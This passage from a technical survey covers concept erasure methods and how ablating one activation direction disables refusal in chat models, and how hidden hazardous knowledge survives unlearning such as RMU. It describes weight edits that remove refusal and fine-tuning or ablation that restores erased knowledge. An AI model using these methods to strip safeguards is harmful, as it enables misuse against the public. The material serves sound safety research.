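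Suppose the task is to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and the sensitive attribute is whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a tube, so the diagnosis alone provides a good deal of information about the attribute. He et al. call inferring the attribute from the diagnosis imputation, and permit it because anyone authorised to learn the diagnosis can do it. Conditional leakage is the information the embedding provides about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

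Ordinary linear erasure ignores the task and makes the overall means equal, which He and colleagues call global guardedness. They prove that this conflicts with removing conditional leakage. For example, a linear score for collapsed lungs might average 1 for patients with the condition and 0 for those without it, whether or not they have a tube. The score then reveals nothing about the tube beyond the diagnosis. But if 90% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, against 10% of those without one, the score averages 0.9 with a tube and 0.1 without. Global guardedness requires these two averages to be equal.

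One way to remove it is to lower the score of everyone with a tube by 0.8:

| Patient | Average score before erasure | Average score after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Tube, collapsed lung | 1 | 0.2 |
| Tube, no collapsed lung | 0 | −0.8 |
| No tube, collapsed lung | 1 | 1 |
| No tube, no collapsed lung | 0 | 0 |

Both groups now average 0.1. But among patients with the same diagnosis, those with a tube now score 0.8 lower than those without, so the erasure has created conditional leakage. It has also made the score worse at detecting a collapsed lung, because treated patients with the condition now score barely above healthy patients.

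The general proof splits the covariance between the embedding E and the attribute Z into parts:

Cov(E, Z) = (1 − q)c₀ + q c₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here q is the share of examples with task label 1, and c₀ and c₁ are the covariances of E and Z among examples with task labels 0 and 1. For the same two groups, ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the shares of examples that have the attribute, and μ₀ and μ₁ are the mean embeddings. Global guardedness makes the left side zero. If the task and the attribute are associated and the embedding keeps a linear signal for the task, ρ₁ − ρ₀ and μ₁ − μ₀ are both nonzero. The first two terms must then cancel the last, so c₀ and c₁ cannot both be zero, and at least one diagnosis group must contain linear information about the attribute.

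The same conflict arises with stronger erasure that makes the embedding fully independent of the attribute. He et al. prove that, as long as task and attribute are associated, such an embedding either contains no information about the task or leaks the attribute among examples with the same task label.

They measured how much this matters on CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They tested four vision models on 85 pairs of attributes, treating one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the sensitive attribute. They reported AUROC, the probability that a random example with the attribute gets a higher score than a random example without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

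After LEACE, linear attackers scored 0.54–0.55 on new people, but nonlinear attackers scored 0.86–0.90. Attackers who also knew the task label scored 0.86–0.90 on examples with the same label. LEACE left 92–97% of the original conditional leakage in place.

Most of that leakage is nonlinear and would exist even if the two kinds of guardedness did not conflict. The linear leakage, which the proof concerns, was much smaller. For CLIP, one of the vision models, a linear attacker who knew the task label reached 0.58 on average and 0.62 on the most strongly associated third of pairs. Most pairs were only weakly associated.

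The chest radiographs are a harder case. They came from 19,237 examinations at a New Zealand hospital, and 88% of those with a chest tube also showed a collapsed lung, against 11% of the rest. Someone who knew only the diagnosis could predict whether a patient had a chest tube with an AUROC of 0.886. After LEACE, an attacker with only the embedding reached 0.804. Among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker still reached 0.771, down from 0.870 before erasure. The embedding therefore still revealed information about the tube beyond the diagnosis, which an auditor would miss by comparing only 0.804 with 0.886.

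LEACE also made the agreed task, detecting collapsed lungs, harder for a linear classifier. The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and 73% of that loss came from comparing patients with a tube to patients without one, as in the example. A nonlinear classifier's AUROC fell by only 0.021, so LEACE had hidden much of the diagnosis from linear classifiers without removing it.

He and colleagues propose a variant, TC-LEACE, that removes the difference between attribute groups within each task label and leaves the permitted association alone. For a binary task and attribute, this means removing at most two directions. It raised the linear classifier's AUROC for collapsed lungs to 0.865, while conditional leakage stayed about the same at 0.767. TC-LEACE therefore harms task performance less than LEACE but is no safer against nonlinear attackers. On CelebA, its advantage appeared only for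 strongly associated pairs, and the planned test over all pairs was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

Some of the leakage in both datasets comes from fitting the eraser on limited data. To isolate the effect the proof predicts, He and colleagues fitted LEACE on the same radiographs that the attacker would see. A linear attacker who knew the diagnosis then reached 0.564 in one diagnosis group and 0.530 in the other, while TC-LEACE reduced these to 0.502 and 0.483. The conflict is therefore real but explains only a small share of what attackers recovered. The medical evidence also comes from a single pair of labels, and each test set had only 34 images that showed a tube but no collapsed lung.

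### How nonlinear erasers work

An eraser has to match more than the class means to stop nonlinear probes. One approach is to apply linear erasure after a fixed nonlinear transformation, for example to both b and b². This protects against predictors that are linear in those features, but a different nonlinear predictor may succeed. When Iskander and colleagues tested an eraser of this type on word vectors, a nonlinear classifier still recovered gender with 96.2% accuracy.

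Their own method trains a neural network to predict the concept and then moves every vector to the network's decision boundary, where the network is undecided. If f(x) is the network's score, with zero marking the boundary, the edit is

x′ = x − f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

where ∇f(x) is the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. The procedure then repeats with a new network. With a linear classifier the formula reduces to INLP. With the score f(b) = |b| − 2, it moves 3 and 1 to 2, and −3 and −1 to −2. The classes become indistinguishable and the sign of b survives, which no linear edit could achieve. Real concepts are less tidy. On the word vectors, the method reduced the nonlinear classifier's accuracy to 69.9%, well below the results for INLP and R-LACE but well above chance.

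*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2025) presents Obliviator, an erasure method that aims for full statistical independence between a vector and a label. If the two are dependent in any way, some function of the vector, such as b² in the example, must correlate with some function of the label. Obliviator measures this dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up squared covariances over a large family of smooth functions. With a suitable family, HSIC is zero only when the vector and the label are independent.

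Nobody has to list the functions. A kernel, a formula for how similar two items are, represents all of them implicitly. For n examples, the estimate is

HSIC ≈ (1/n²) trace(KHLH)

K contains the similarity of every pair of vectors, L contains the similarity of every pair of labels, and H subtracts averages. The result is large when examples with similar vectors tend to have similar labels.

Each round of Obliviator first trains a small network to transform the vectors so that their HSIC with the unwanted concept falls while their HSIC with the original vectors, and with task labels if there are any, stays high. It then looks for functions of the transformed vectors that correlate strongly with the information worth keeping and not at all with the unwanted concept. Their values become the input to the next round. Akbari and colleagues use many small rounds because a single optimisation with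 such opposed goals would probably produce a poor trade-off.

LEOPARD, from Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, keeps the edit linear. It learns an orthogonal projection after which the whole distribution of vectors, and not just its mean, is as similar as possible across classes. Its measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose square for two classes is

MMD² = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

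If similarity is the product of two numbers, this gives the squared distance between the class means, which is zero for b. With a Gaussian similarity of width 1, which falls off with distance, the result for b is about 0.93. LEOPARD would therefore detect the difference between the classes, but because it is a projection, it could remove that difference only by deleting b.

The user chooses how many dimensions LEOPARD keeps. Saillenfest and Lemberger got better results when they removed the difference in means with a version of LEACE before applying LEOPARD to the remaining dimensions. The MMD objective does not directly force the means to match, and without this first step, strong linear signals hampered the search.

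### What nonlinear erasure costs

The price in dimensions can be high. BERT represents a biography with 768 numbers, and LEACE removes gender from linear view by deleting one direction, with little loss in predicting professions. Saillenfest and Lemberger's results on the same kind of data show what it takes to defeat nonlinear probes as well:

| Representation of biographies | Dimensions kept | Gender accuracy, nonlinear probe | Profession accuracy |
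|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Always guessing the largest class | none | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Deleting four-fifths of the dimensions brought gender accuracy close to chance and lowered profession accuracy by 14.5 points. Going from 150 to 50 dimensions lowered gender accuracy by less than two more points and profession accuracy by another 11. An attacker who tried to remove all information about harmfulness from a chat model's activations might degrade the model similarly, whereas directional ablation leaves most of that information in place and does little damage.

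The loss in task accuracy varies a good deal between datasets. On tweets, LEOPARD had to reduce the vectors to 15 dimensions to lower a race probe's accuracy from 88.0% to 57.2%, and sentiment accuracy fell by 5.6 points. Two older nonlinear erasers, FaRM and KRaM, lowered the race probe to 53.7% with a loss of only 1.9 points in sentiment accuracy. They have an advantage when a concept is spread over many dimensions because they can bend the space instead of deleting parts of it. On biographies, though, they lowered profession accuracy by 24 points or more.

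Akbari and colleagues report that even after the best earlier erasure methods, nonlinear probes scored 8 to 14 points above chance across three datasets. Obliviator brought them close to chance and kept higher task accuracy at every level of erasure. Its loss in task accuracy depended on the model and on whether task labels were available. When Obliviator used profession labels to erase gender from biographies encoded by a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, profession accuracy fell only mildly. The loss was larger with BERT. Akbari and colleagues conclude that much of the loss reflects how a particular model entangles gender with profession, and that more capable models entangle them less.

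Fully erasing a concept unavoidably removes some information about anything correlated with it. If most nurses in a dataset are women, a perfect profession classifier reveals something about gender, so vectors that are fully independent of gender cannot support one. The proof by He and colleagues supports this conclusion for a binary task. Although Obliviator makes gender unreadable overall, gender may still be readable among people in the same profession.

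*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* compares seven erasers at low linear leakage and reports accuracy on the combination of task label and concept where it is lowest. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the type of bird correlates with the background, this accuracy was 56.5% before erasure. It fell to 27.9% after INLP, 18.7% after Obliviator and 13.7% after both LEACE and LEOPARD. On a set of biographies it fell from 78.8% to between 44% and 60%, but on a tweet dataset every method raised it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the nonlinear erasers, because it matches methods by how much linear probes can recover and does not measure protection against nonlinear ones.

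The same experiments suggest that removing the unwanted concept can do less damage to the task if the vectors are first transformed to limit that damage. On Waterbirds, this step raised worst-group accuracy after LEACE from 13.7% to 74.5%, which is higher than it was before any erasure.

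## How removing one direction disables refusal

Linear erasure left much of the information about gender in place, and directional ablation should likewise leave much of the information about harmfulness. Most of the evidence suggests that it does, yet the edited models stop refusing. This is probably because the layers that produce refusals depend on the part that was removed and are not retrained to use the rest.

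### The single-direction experiments

Arditi and colleagues hypothesized that refusal depends on a bottleneck. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the post that first described the work, they proposed that many different harmful requests lead a model to express one intermediate feature, roughly "should refuse", and that the model declines once this feature is in the residual stream. If so, erasing the feature should stop refusals, which would show that it is necessary, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests, which would show that it is sufficient.

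"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested whether one direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal in 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers chose one vector, the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. To test necessity, they removed this vector's direction from the activations at every layer and token while the model answered 100 harmful requests. Refusals fell sharply in all 13 models. A separate safety classifier, which judged the content of the answers, confirmed that the models were giving harmful answers and had not merely stopped using phrases such as "I'm sorry". To test sufficiency, the researchers added the vector to the activations while the models answered 100 harmless requests, and the models refused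 most of them.

Adding the vector at one layer was enough, whereas the ablation covered every layer. This is because a vector added to the residual stream remains available to all later layers, but a later layer can write a removed component back.

The size of the effect varied between models. Arditi and colleagues also tested models with the projection built into their weights on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The table shows the attack success rate, which is the share of requests that got an answer a judge rated harmful. A system prompt is text that a developer or host places before the user's message.

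| Model | With default system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama-2's default system prompt contains lengthy instructions not to give harmful or unethical answers, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. The edited Llama-2 models could probably still follow a written instruction to avoid harm, through a mechanism that did not depend on the removed direction. This offers little protection in practice, since whoever runs an open-weight model also writes the system prompt, but it is an early sign that the edited models could still recognise harmful requests.

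The edit did little damage to the model's other abilities. Scores on standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic mostly changed by less than the margin of error. However, scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. Many of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, so the removed direction may also have contributed to caution on those subjects.

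Other directions may also play a part in refusal. For instance, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of several sets of prompts. The 13 models date from 2023 and 2024, although Brugere and colleagues have since included ablation in a comparison of defences on newer models such as Phi-4 and Qwen3.

### Why the edit can be permanent

The residual stream is a running sum, and projecting a sum gives the same result as projecting each term and then adding:

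(I − r̂r̂ᵀ)(u + v) = (I − r̂r̂ᵀ)u + (I − r̂r̂ᵀ)v

If no part of the model ever writes anything along r̂, the stream never has a component along r̂. Each part produces its output by multiplying some internal vector z by a weight matrix W, and matrix multiplication allows the brackets to move:

(I − r̂r̂ᵀ)(Wz) = [(I − r̂r̂ᵀ)W]z

The left side edits the activation each time the model runs. The right side gives the same result with an edited matrix, which has the same shape as the original and can replace it in the model file. The edited model needs no special code and runs as fast as the original, so one person can make the edit and share the model with people who would not know how to make it.

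### What the erasure theorem covers

Suppose someone computes the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts at one layer and token position, then projects out that direction at the same layer and position. The two class means are then equal, so by the equal-means theorem the edited activations linearly guard harmfulness.

Arditi and colleagues did something different. They took a direction from one place and removed it everywhere. If the difference in means at some other layer is δ, the edit leaves

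δ − (r̂ᵀδ) r̂

which is zero only if δ is parallel to r̂. In the three-number example r̂ was (0.6, 0.8, 0). If the difference in means at a later layer were (3, 4, 12), with length 13, the edit would leave (0, 0, 12), which is 92% of it. A linear probe at that layer might still separate harmful from harmless prompts without difficulty.

Linear guardedness may fail even at the layer r̂ was computed from, because ablation at earlier layers changes the activations that reach it, and the difference in means there may no longer point along r̂. Unlike concept scrubbing, directional ablation doesn't account for these changes, yet it still disables refusal. Linear guardedness throughout the network is therefore not what stops the refusals.

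### Refusal as an affine function

Guardedness is not enough to stop refusals either. Suppose a model refuses when a prompt's projection on some direction exceeds −3, and harmful prompts have a projection of −1 and harmless ones −5. Ablation sets every projection to 0, so the projection no longer distinguishes the two classes, but the model refuses every prompt because 0 is above −3. Setting every projection to −5 would have removed the same information and made the model answer every prompt.

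This difference doesn't affect the erasure theorem, because a new probe's constant term is fitted during training and can offset any uniform shift. The later layers of a finished model are already trained, so they can't adjust to the shift.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, build an account of refusal around this point. A linear function has the value zero at the zero vector, while an affine function may include a constant. Ablation treats zero as the value that means "no refusal". They argue that nothing justifies this, since ordinary activations often lie far from zero and the usual level of a behaviour in a network is rarely none. They measure refusal from the harmless mean, μ₀, instead. If r is the full difference in means and r̂ is its direction, their edit is

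x′ = x − (r̂ᵀx) r̂ + (r̂ᵀμ₀) r̂ + αr

The second term removes the activation's component along r̂, and the third replaces it with the harmless average. The last term moves the activation towards the harmful mean. With α = 0, every prompt has the average harmless projection, and with α = 1, every prompt has the average harmful one.

Earlier methods use only some of these terms. Steering replaces x with x + αr, and ablation replaces x with x − (r̂ᵀx) r̂. The table shows their effect on the four prompts from the three-number example, where the average projection is 2 for the harmless prompts and 7 for the harmful ones.

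| Edit | Harmful A | Harmful B | Harmless C | Harmless D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Steering, subtracting r | 1 | 3 | −5 | −1 |
| Ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablation, then adding r | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Affine edit, α = 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Affine edit, α = 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Steering preserves the differences between prompts. The class means are still 5 apart, so a probe with a shifted threshold would work as well as before. Steering can therefore change what a model does without erasing information. Its effect also depends on where each prompt started, so an amount of steering that stops one refusal may not stop another.

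Marshall and colleagues compared the methods on ten open-weight models, using another language model to judge whether each answer was a refusal. Refusal depended more on α and less on the prompt with the affine edit than with steering, though the prompt still had some influence. The clearest case for the constant term came from Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent model, which carries information in a running state instead of using attention. Ablation made it produce meaningless characters, but with the affine edit it wrote coherent text and complied with the harmful request. The transformers that Arditi and colleagues tested presumably have harmless projections close enough to zero for plain ablation to work.

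Marshall and colleagues also tried LEACE in preliminary experiments. It gave no better control over refusal, and in many cases the control was worse. They suggest that their directions may have been imperfect, or that linear methods may be unable to erase refusal fully. Another possible factor is that standard LEACE moves both class means to the overall mean, which in the example is 4.5, halfway between the harmless and harmful averages. This suits the goal of changing the data as little as possible, but it may leave a model halfway to refusing.

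### Fixed and retrained readers

The later part of the same network or a separate classifier can use a representation. The fairness attacker can train a new classifier on the edited vectors. In a chat model under directional ablation, the rest of the model uses the edited vectors. Its weights were fixed before the edit, and the attacker has no reason to retrain it.

Take the coordinate b again, which was ±3 in one class and ±1 in the other. Let the first class be harmful prompts, and add a second coordinate, a:

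| Prompts | a | b | Response | Response after setting a to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4 | +3 or −3 | Refuses | Answers |
| Harmless | 0 | +1 or −1 | Answers | Answers |

The model refuses when a exceeds 2. The class means are (4, 0) and (0, 0), so the difference in means lies along a, and setting a to zero is exactly mean projection. The harmless prompts already have a = 0, so the affine correction would make no difference. After the edit, the model never refuses. The edit leaves b unchanged, though, and the rule "b above 2 or below −2 means harmful" identifies every harmful prompt. A nonlinear classifier trained on the edited activations would learn this rule, but the model has no part that applies it.

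Safety training can leave a signal as reliable as b unused because different rules can produce the same correct responses. Before the edit, a model could refuse when a is large, when b is far from zero, or when either is true, and all three rules would give the same answer to every prompt. Training that rewards correct responses therefore cannot favour one rule over another on that basis, and no test of the unedited model's answers can reveal which one it learned. The rules give different answers only when someone removes a, and a model with the third rule would still refuse. *HARC* (2026), a fine-tuning method that couples a model's harmfulness and refusal directions, is one attempt to make refusal depend on b as well as a.

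The information that survives in b can protect refusal only if it reaches the refusal decision by a path that does not go through a. Suppose an early layer sets a = 4 when b is far from zero, and later layers use a to decide whether to refuse. Refusal then depends entirely on b, but removing a still disables it. Even if a later layer computes a from b again, ablation at every layer removes it again.

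### Fairness classifiers that need retraining

Fairness researchers ran into the same problem when they wanted to delete gender from vectors and keep using their existing classifiers for other tasks. Shao and colleagues report that a classifier trained on the original vectors often stops working on the projected ones, both with their own method, SAL, and with INLP. They therefore retrained the classifiers after each projection, as Ravfogel and colleagues had.

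For the task of predicting professions from biographies, they tested the original classifiers without retraining them, using mixtures of the original and projected vectors in varying proportions. As the share of projected vectors rose, accuracy fell for both profession and gender. With INLP, profession accuracy fell much more steeply once projected vectors made up more than about 40% of the mixture.

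The information about professions was mostly still there. After SAL removed two directions from BERT's vectors, a retrained classifier reached 78% accuracy, compared with 80% before any removal. After INLP, which removes many more directions, accuracy was 69%. The original classifier must therefore have performed poorly on SAL's output mainly because its weights were fixed. Ablation likewise changes the input to the parts of the model that produce refusals but leaves their weights fixed.

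### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

The a-and-b example assumes that a model can represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence of this in real models. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the tokens that a chat template adds to mark the end of the user's turn. Removing those added tokens made models refuse far fewer harmful requests, which suggested that refusal often forms at those tokens.

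Harmfulness and refusal can be separated by looking at cases where the model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the prompt, the activations grouped by behaviour, so harmful requests that the model accepted sat with the harmless ones it accepted. At the end of the instruction, which comes earlier, they grouped by harmfulness, whether or not the model refused. The difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests at this earlier point gave a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction.

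Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request can make a model refuse, so refusals alone cannot show that the two play different roles. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question about whether the request could cause harm and told the model to answer "No" or "Certainly". The model normally answers "No" for a harmless request. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

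The first of these results is more convincing than the second. A commenter on the researchers' post pointed out that "No" is not a refusal to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by prompting words associated with refusal. "No" could be one of those words. The second result would then look the same whether the direction had no effect on the model's judgement or simply pushed the model towards saying "No". The harmfulness direction pushed the model away from "No", so it cannot just be another way of producing refusal words.

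The paper also introduces Latent Guard, a detector that classifies requests by the model's own harmfulness signal. On prompts that use persuasion to get past refusal, it reached 75% accuracy with the Qwen2 model, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe requests, reached 17.8%. The harmfulness signal also persisted after fine-tuning trained the model to accept harmful requests. Persuasion and fine-tuning differ from directional ablation, but in both cases refusal failed while the model retained information about harmfulness.

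However, a harmfulness direction taken from the end of an instruction can pick up more than harmfulness. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed such a direction for models from 75 pretraining runs, and in 71 of them the projections largely reflected which token the instruction ended with. For example, if harmful prompts in a dataset end with a full stop more often than harmless ones, the difference in means will partly be a punctuation direction. The clusters on their own are therefore weaker evidence than they appear. But the direction did not capture only punctuation, because models trained on the same recipe still agreed about as closely on it as on the refusal direction when only prompts with the same last token were compared. Punctuation also wouldn't easily explain why adding the direction changes a model's answer about harm.

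### What a model still knows after ablation

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) ablated the refusal direction in OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter open model, which cut refusals from 25% to zero. In the ablated model, a linear probe could still identify moral content in the activations with 100% accuracy, and the model's accuracy at judging whether actions were right or wrong hardly changed, going from 75% to 73%.

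Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the a-and-b example, but the match is not exact. The probe separated moral from neutral text rather than harmful from harmless requests. OLMo-3 also refused only a quarter of the test requests to begin with, so there was little refusal to remove.

A second experiment asked which information affects the refusal signal in the first place. Reblitz-Richardson took 42 pairs of closely matched requests on which the model's moral judgement differed, and copied parts of the activations from one request of each pair into the other. Copying everything shifted both the signal for refusal and the signal for moral judgement. The experiment then restricted the copying to a few directions that carry moral content, and measured how much of the full shift remained:

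| Moral directions copied | Share of the shift in moral judgement | Share of the shift in refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Copying a single harmfulness direction produced 33% of the shift in refusal, at least as much as copying any number of moral directions. As more moral directions were copied, the shift in moral judgement kept growing, while the shift in refusal levelled off. About three-quarters of the shift in refusal came from outside the moral directions. The sample is small, and the confidence interval for the overall gap between the two signals (−0.07 to 0.39) includes zero. The levelling-off is better supported, because it appeared separately in both of the groups that made up the 42 pairs.

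Other measurements suggest why the refusal signal is so easy to remove. In the four models studied, activations at the template token just before the answer varied along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, compared with more than 33 at content tokens. Safety training also appears to create most of the refusal direction. In OLMo-3, the final direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with its closest equivalent before that training (identical directions have a cosine of 1, and unrelated ones are close to 0). The directions for moral content, however, formed before safety training, which rotated them by about 40 degrees, after which they stopped changing.

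Llama-3.1-8B was an exception. The moral directions accounted for 85% of the shift in refusal and 79% of the shift in moral judgement, so refusal drew on moral content about as broadly as judgement did. Ablating the refusal direction also reduced the model's accuracy at moral judgement from 75% to 60%, whereas removing random directions left it at about 75%. In this model, ablation removed some of the model's knowledge, or at least made it harder to use.

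Llama's refusals could be removed even though they drew on a broad range of information. However much information goes into the decision to refuse, an attacker can remove the decision if the model then passes it on along one direction. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether training refusal to draw on more of a model's moral knowledge would make it harder to remove. The Llama result suggests that the model would also need more than one path from that knowledge to its response.

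### Self-repair by later layers

Language models sometimes seem to compensate for damage, so later layers might have restored refusal after the direction was removed. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues removed the output of one attention layer while a model was recalling facts, and another layer made up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation after the removal of single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. This occurred on ordinary text and in several models, but the compensation was incomplete and varied from head to head.

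Directional ablation is harder to repair than the loss of a head or a layer. If a head is removed, a later one can write the same signal. But ablating a direction at every layer also removes any replacement that a later layer writes along it. A successful repair would have to use a different direction that the layers producing refusals already respond to.

The compensation may not be a response to damage at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it comes from counterweights that operate all the time. They changed the strength of a signal by varying amounts and measured how parts of the model further along reacted. In four models, 68 of the 81 downstream directions they examined followed a simple rule:

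E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the size of the change, "own" is the part of the response that doesn't depend on λ, and γ is a coefficient that is the same with or without an ablation. The component counteracts or reinforces the signal, depending on the sign of γ.

For example, suppose a component always subtracts 30% of a signal. When the signal is 10, the component contributes −3 and the total is 7. If an experimenter removes the signal, the component contributes nothing and the total is 0. The total falls by 7 instead of 10 only because the component has stopped subtracting, although it appears to have repaired 3 points of damage. Such a component responds to a but not to b, so it could not bring refusal back. However, Ahmad and colleagues studied models giving verdicts on factual statements, and the rule might not hold for refusal.

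### Removing more than the difference in means

If refusal stopped because the model lost information about harmfulness, removing more of that information should disable refusal more thoroughly. Rocchetti (2026), in *Removing refusal in LLMs*, compared directional ablation with INLP on five chat models with 1.8 to 8 billion parameters.

INLP generally removed refusal, but it was not consistently better at this than ablating one direction. The first direction it found was close to the difference in means, and the later ones seemed to add more noise than signal. Removing the later ones also did more damage, and INLP made the Qwen and Yi models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. A safety classifier labeled fewer answers unsafe after INLP than after directional ablation, especially in those two models, perhaps because a damaged model gives less useful answers to all requests, including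 harmful ones.

Rocchetti also tried a stronger edit that reflects activations across zero along the INLP directions, expecting it to make harmful prompts look harmless. It worked only in some models and made Gemma repeat itself. The affine account may explain why, since reflection in the three-number example would move harmful prompt A from 6 to −6, far below the harmless average of 2.

These results are consistent with a fixed reader that depends mainly on one direction. However, they come from small models, and refusals were counted by searching for stock phrases. Rocchetti also notes that INLP might do better with other settings. *Refusal Beyond a Single Direction* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, 2026), a later paper on the same comparison, still calls it preliminary.

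Not every model fits this account. Brugere and colleagues report that matching both the means and the covariances of harmful and harmless activations sometimes removes refusal that remains after mean removal. This suggests that the later layers of some models already respond to nonlinear differences, such as the wider spread of b among harmful prompts.

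## Unlearning and added safety vectors

Refusal fails when an attacker removes a signal that later layers depend on. In unlearning by redirection, the defender instead adds a disturbance that keeps later layers from using knowledge stored in the model, and the attacker tries to remove that disturbance.

### Redirecting activations on hazardous topics

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that stand in for hazardous knowledge, together with a method for making a model fail them. Its developers later turned the method into representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). Both versions fine-tune a model on two sets of text, a forget set on the hazardous topic and a retain set of ordinary text such as Wikipedia articles. The training minimises

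L = L_forget + α L_retain

L_forget = average of ‖h(x) − t‖² over the forget set

L_retain = average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over the retain set

Here h(x) is the activation at a chosen layer of the model being trained, h₀(x) is the activation at the same layer in a frozen copy of the original model, and t is a target. The forget term pushes activations on the hazardous topic towards t, the retain term keeps all other activations close to their original values, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

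In the first version, the target was h₀(x) + cv, where v was the difference between activations for prompts that call the model a novice at some topic and prompts that call it an expert. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) gives RMU's target as cu instead, where u is a random unit vector and c sets its length. If training reached the first target exactly, anyone could subtract cv and get the original activation back. Every hazardous text would have the same activation at that layer if training reached cu exactly, so the activation would contain nothing about the text's content. Real training misses its target, though, and the remaining differences between activations can carry information.

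The random vector has to stay the same throughout training. Under a squared error, the best response to a changing target is the average of all the targets, and random vectors pointing in all directions average to zero. If the random vector is added to the original activation, the model would therefore learn to leave its activations unchanged. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this variant on Zephyr-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. A fixed vector cut accuracy on the hazardous questions from 54.4% to 26.5%, while a new vector at every step only cut it to 53.1%.

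*The WMDP Benchmark* reported these results for its first version. Guessing gives 25%, and MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge.

| Model | Biology questions | Cybersecurity questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, unlearned | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B, unlearned | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

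The experimenters also trained linear probes to pick the right answers from the unlearned models' activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance, and the experimenters took this as a sign that the method had not merely hidden the knowledge. But linear probes can miss information that a nonlinear probe could recover, and they test activations rather than weights. The training had changed only three neighbouring layers, so whatever the other layers stored was still there.

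### The 2024 recovery result

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested a published RMU version of Zephyr-7B, assuming an attacker with full access to the model. They scored it on 1,273 biology questions by taking the option the model gave the highest probability, so that a refusal could not hide an answer. Accuracy was 64.4% before unlearning and 29.9% after it. Removing a single direction from the activations raised accuracy to 54.2%, and removing several raised it to 64.7%. Removing directions did not change the weights, so it could not have taught the model anything, and the knowledge must have survived the unlearning.

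Reading answers directly from the residual stream still reached only 31.8%, much like the earlier linear probes. The two findings are compatible because RMU disturbs the stream so badly that little can be read from it, but the layers that store and use the knowledge work again once the disturbance is gone.

Łucki and colleagues ran the same tests on two other methods. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to give hazardous answers a lower probability, reduced accuracy to 29.5%, and training a model to refuse questions on the topic reduced it to 27.9%. NPO lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it to 57.1%. A little fine-tuning on text that contained none of the hazardous knowledge raised accuracy to 52.7% for the NPO model, 57.0% for the refusal-trained model and 61.6% for the RMU model. More of the same fine-tuning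 fully restored the knowledge in all three. In this comparison, RMU hid knowledge less securely than ordinary refusal training did. The scores overstate what an attacker gains because they come from multiple-choice questions, and some models that could again converse about the topic often gave wrong and overconfident answers.

### Side effects of the target vector

RMU's random vector is meaningless to the model. In a space with thousands of dimensions, it is also almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to any given concept. Dang and colleagues give a bound for a random unit vector in d dimensions: its cosine with a fixed direction exceeds ε in size with probability at most

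2 exp(−(d − 1)ε² / 2)

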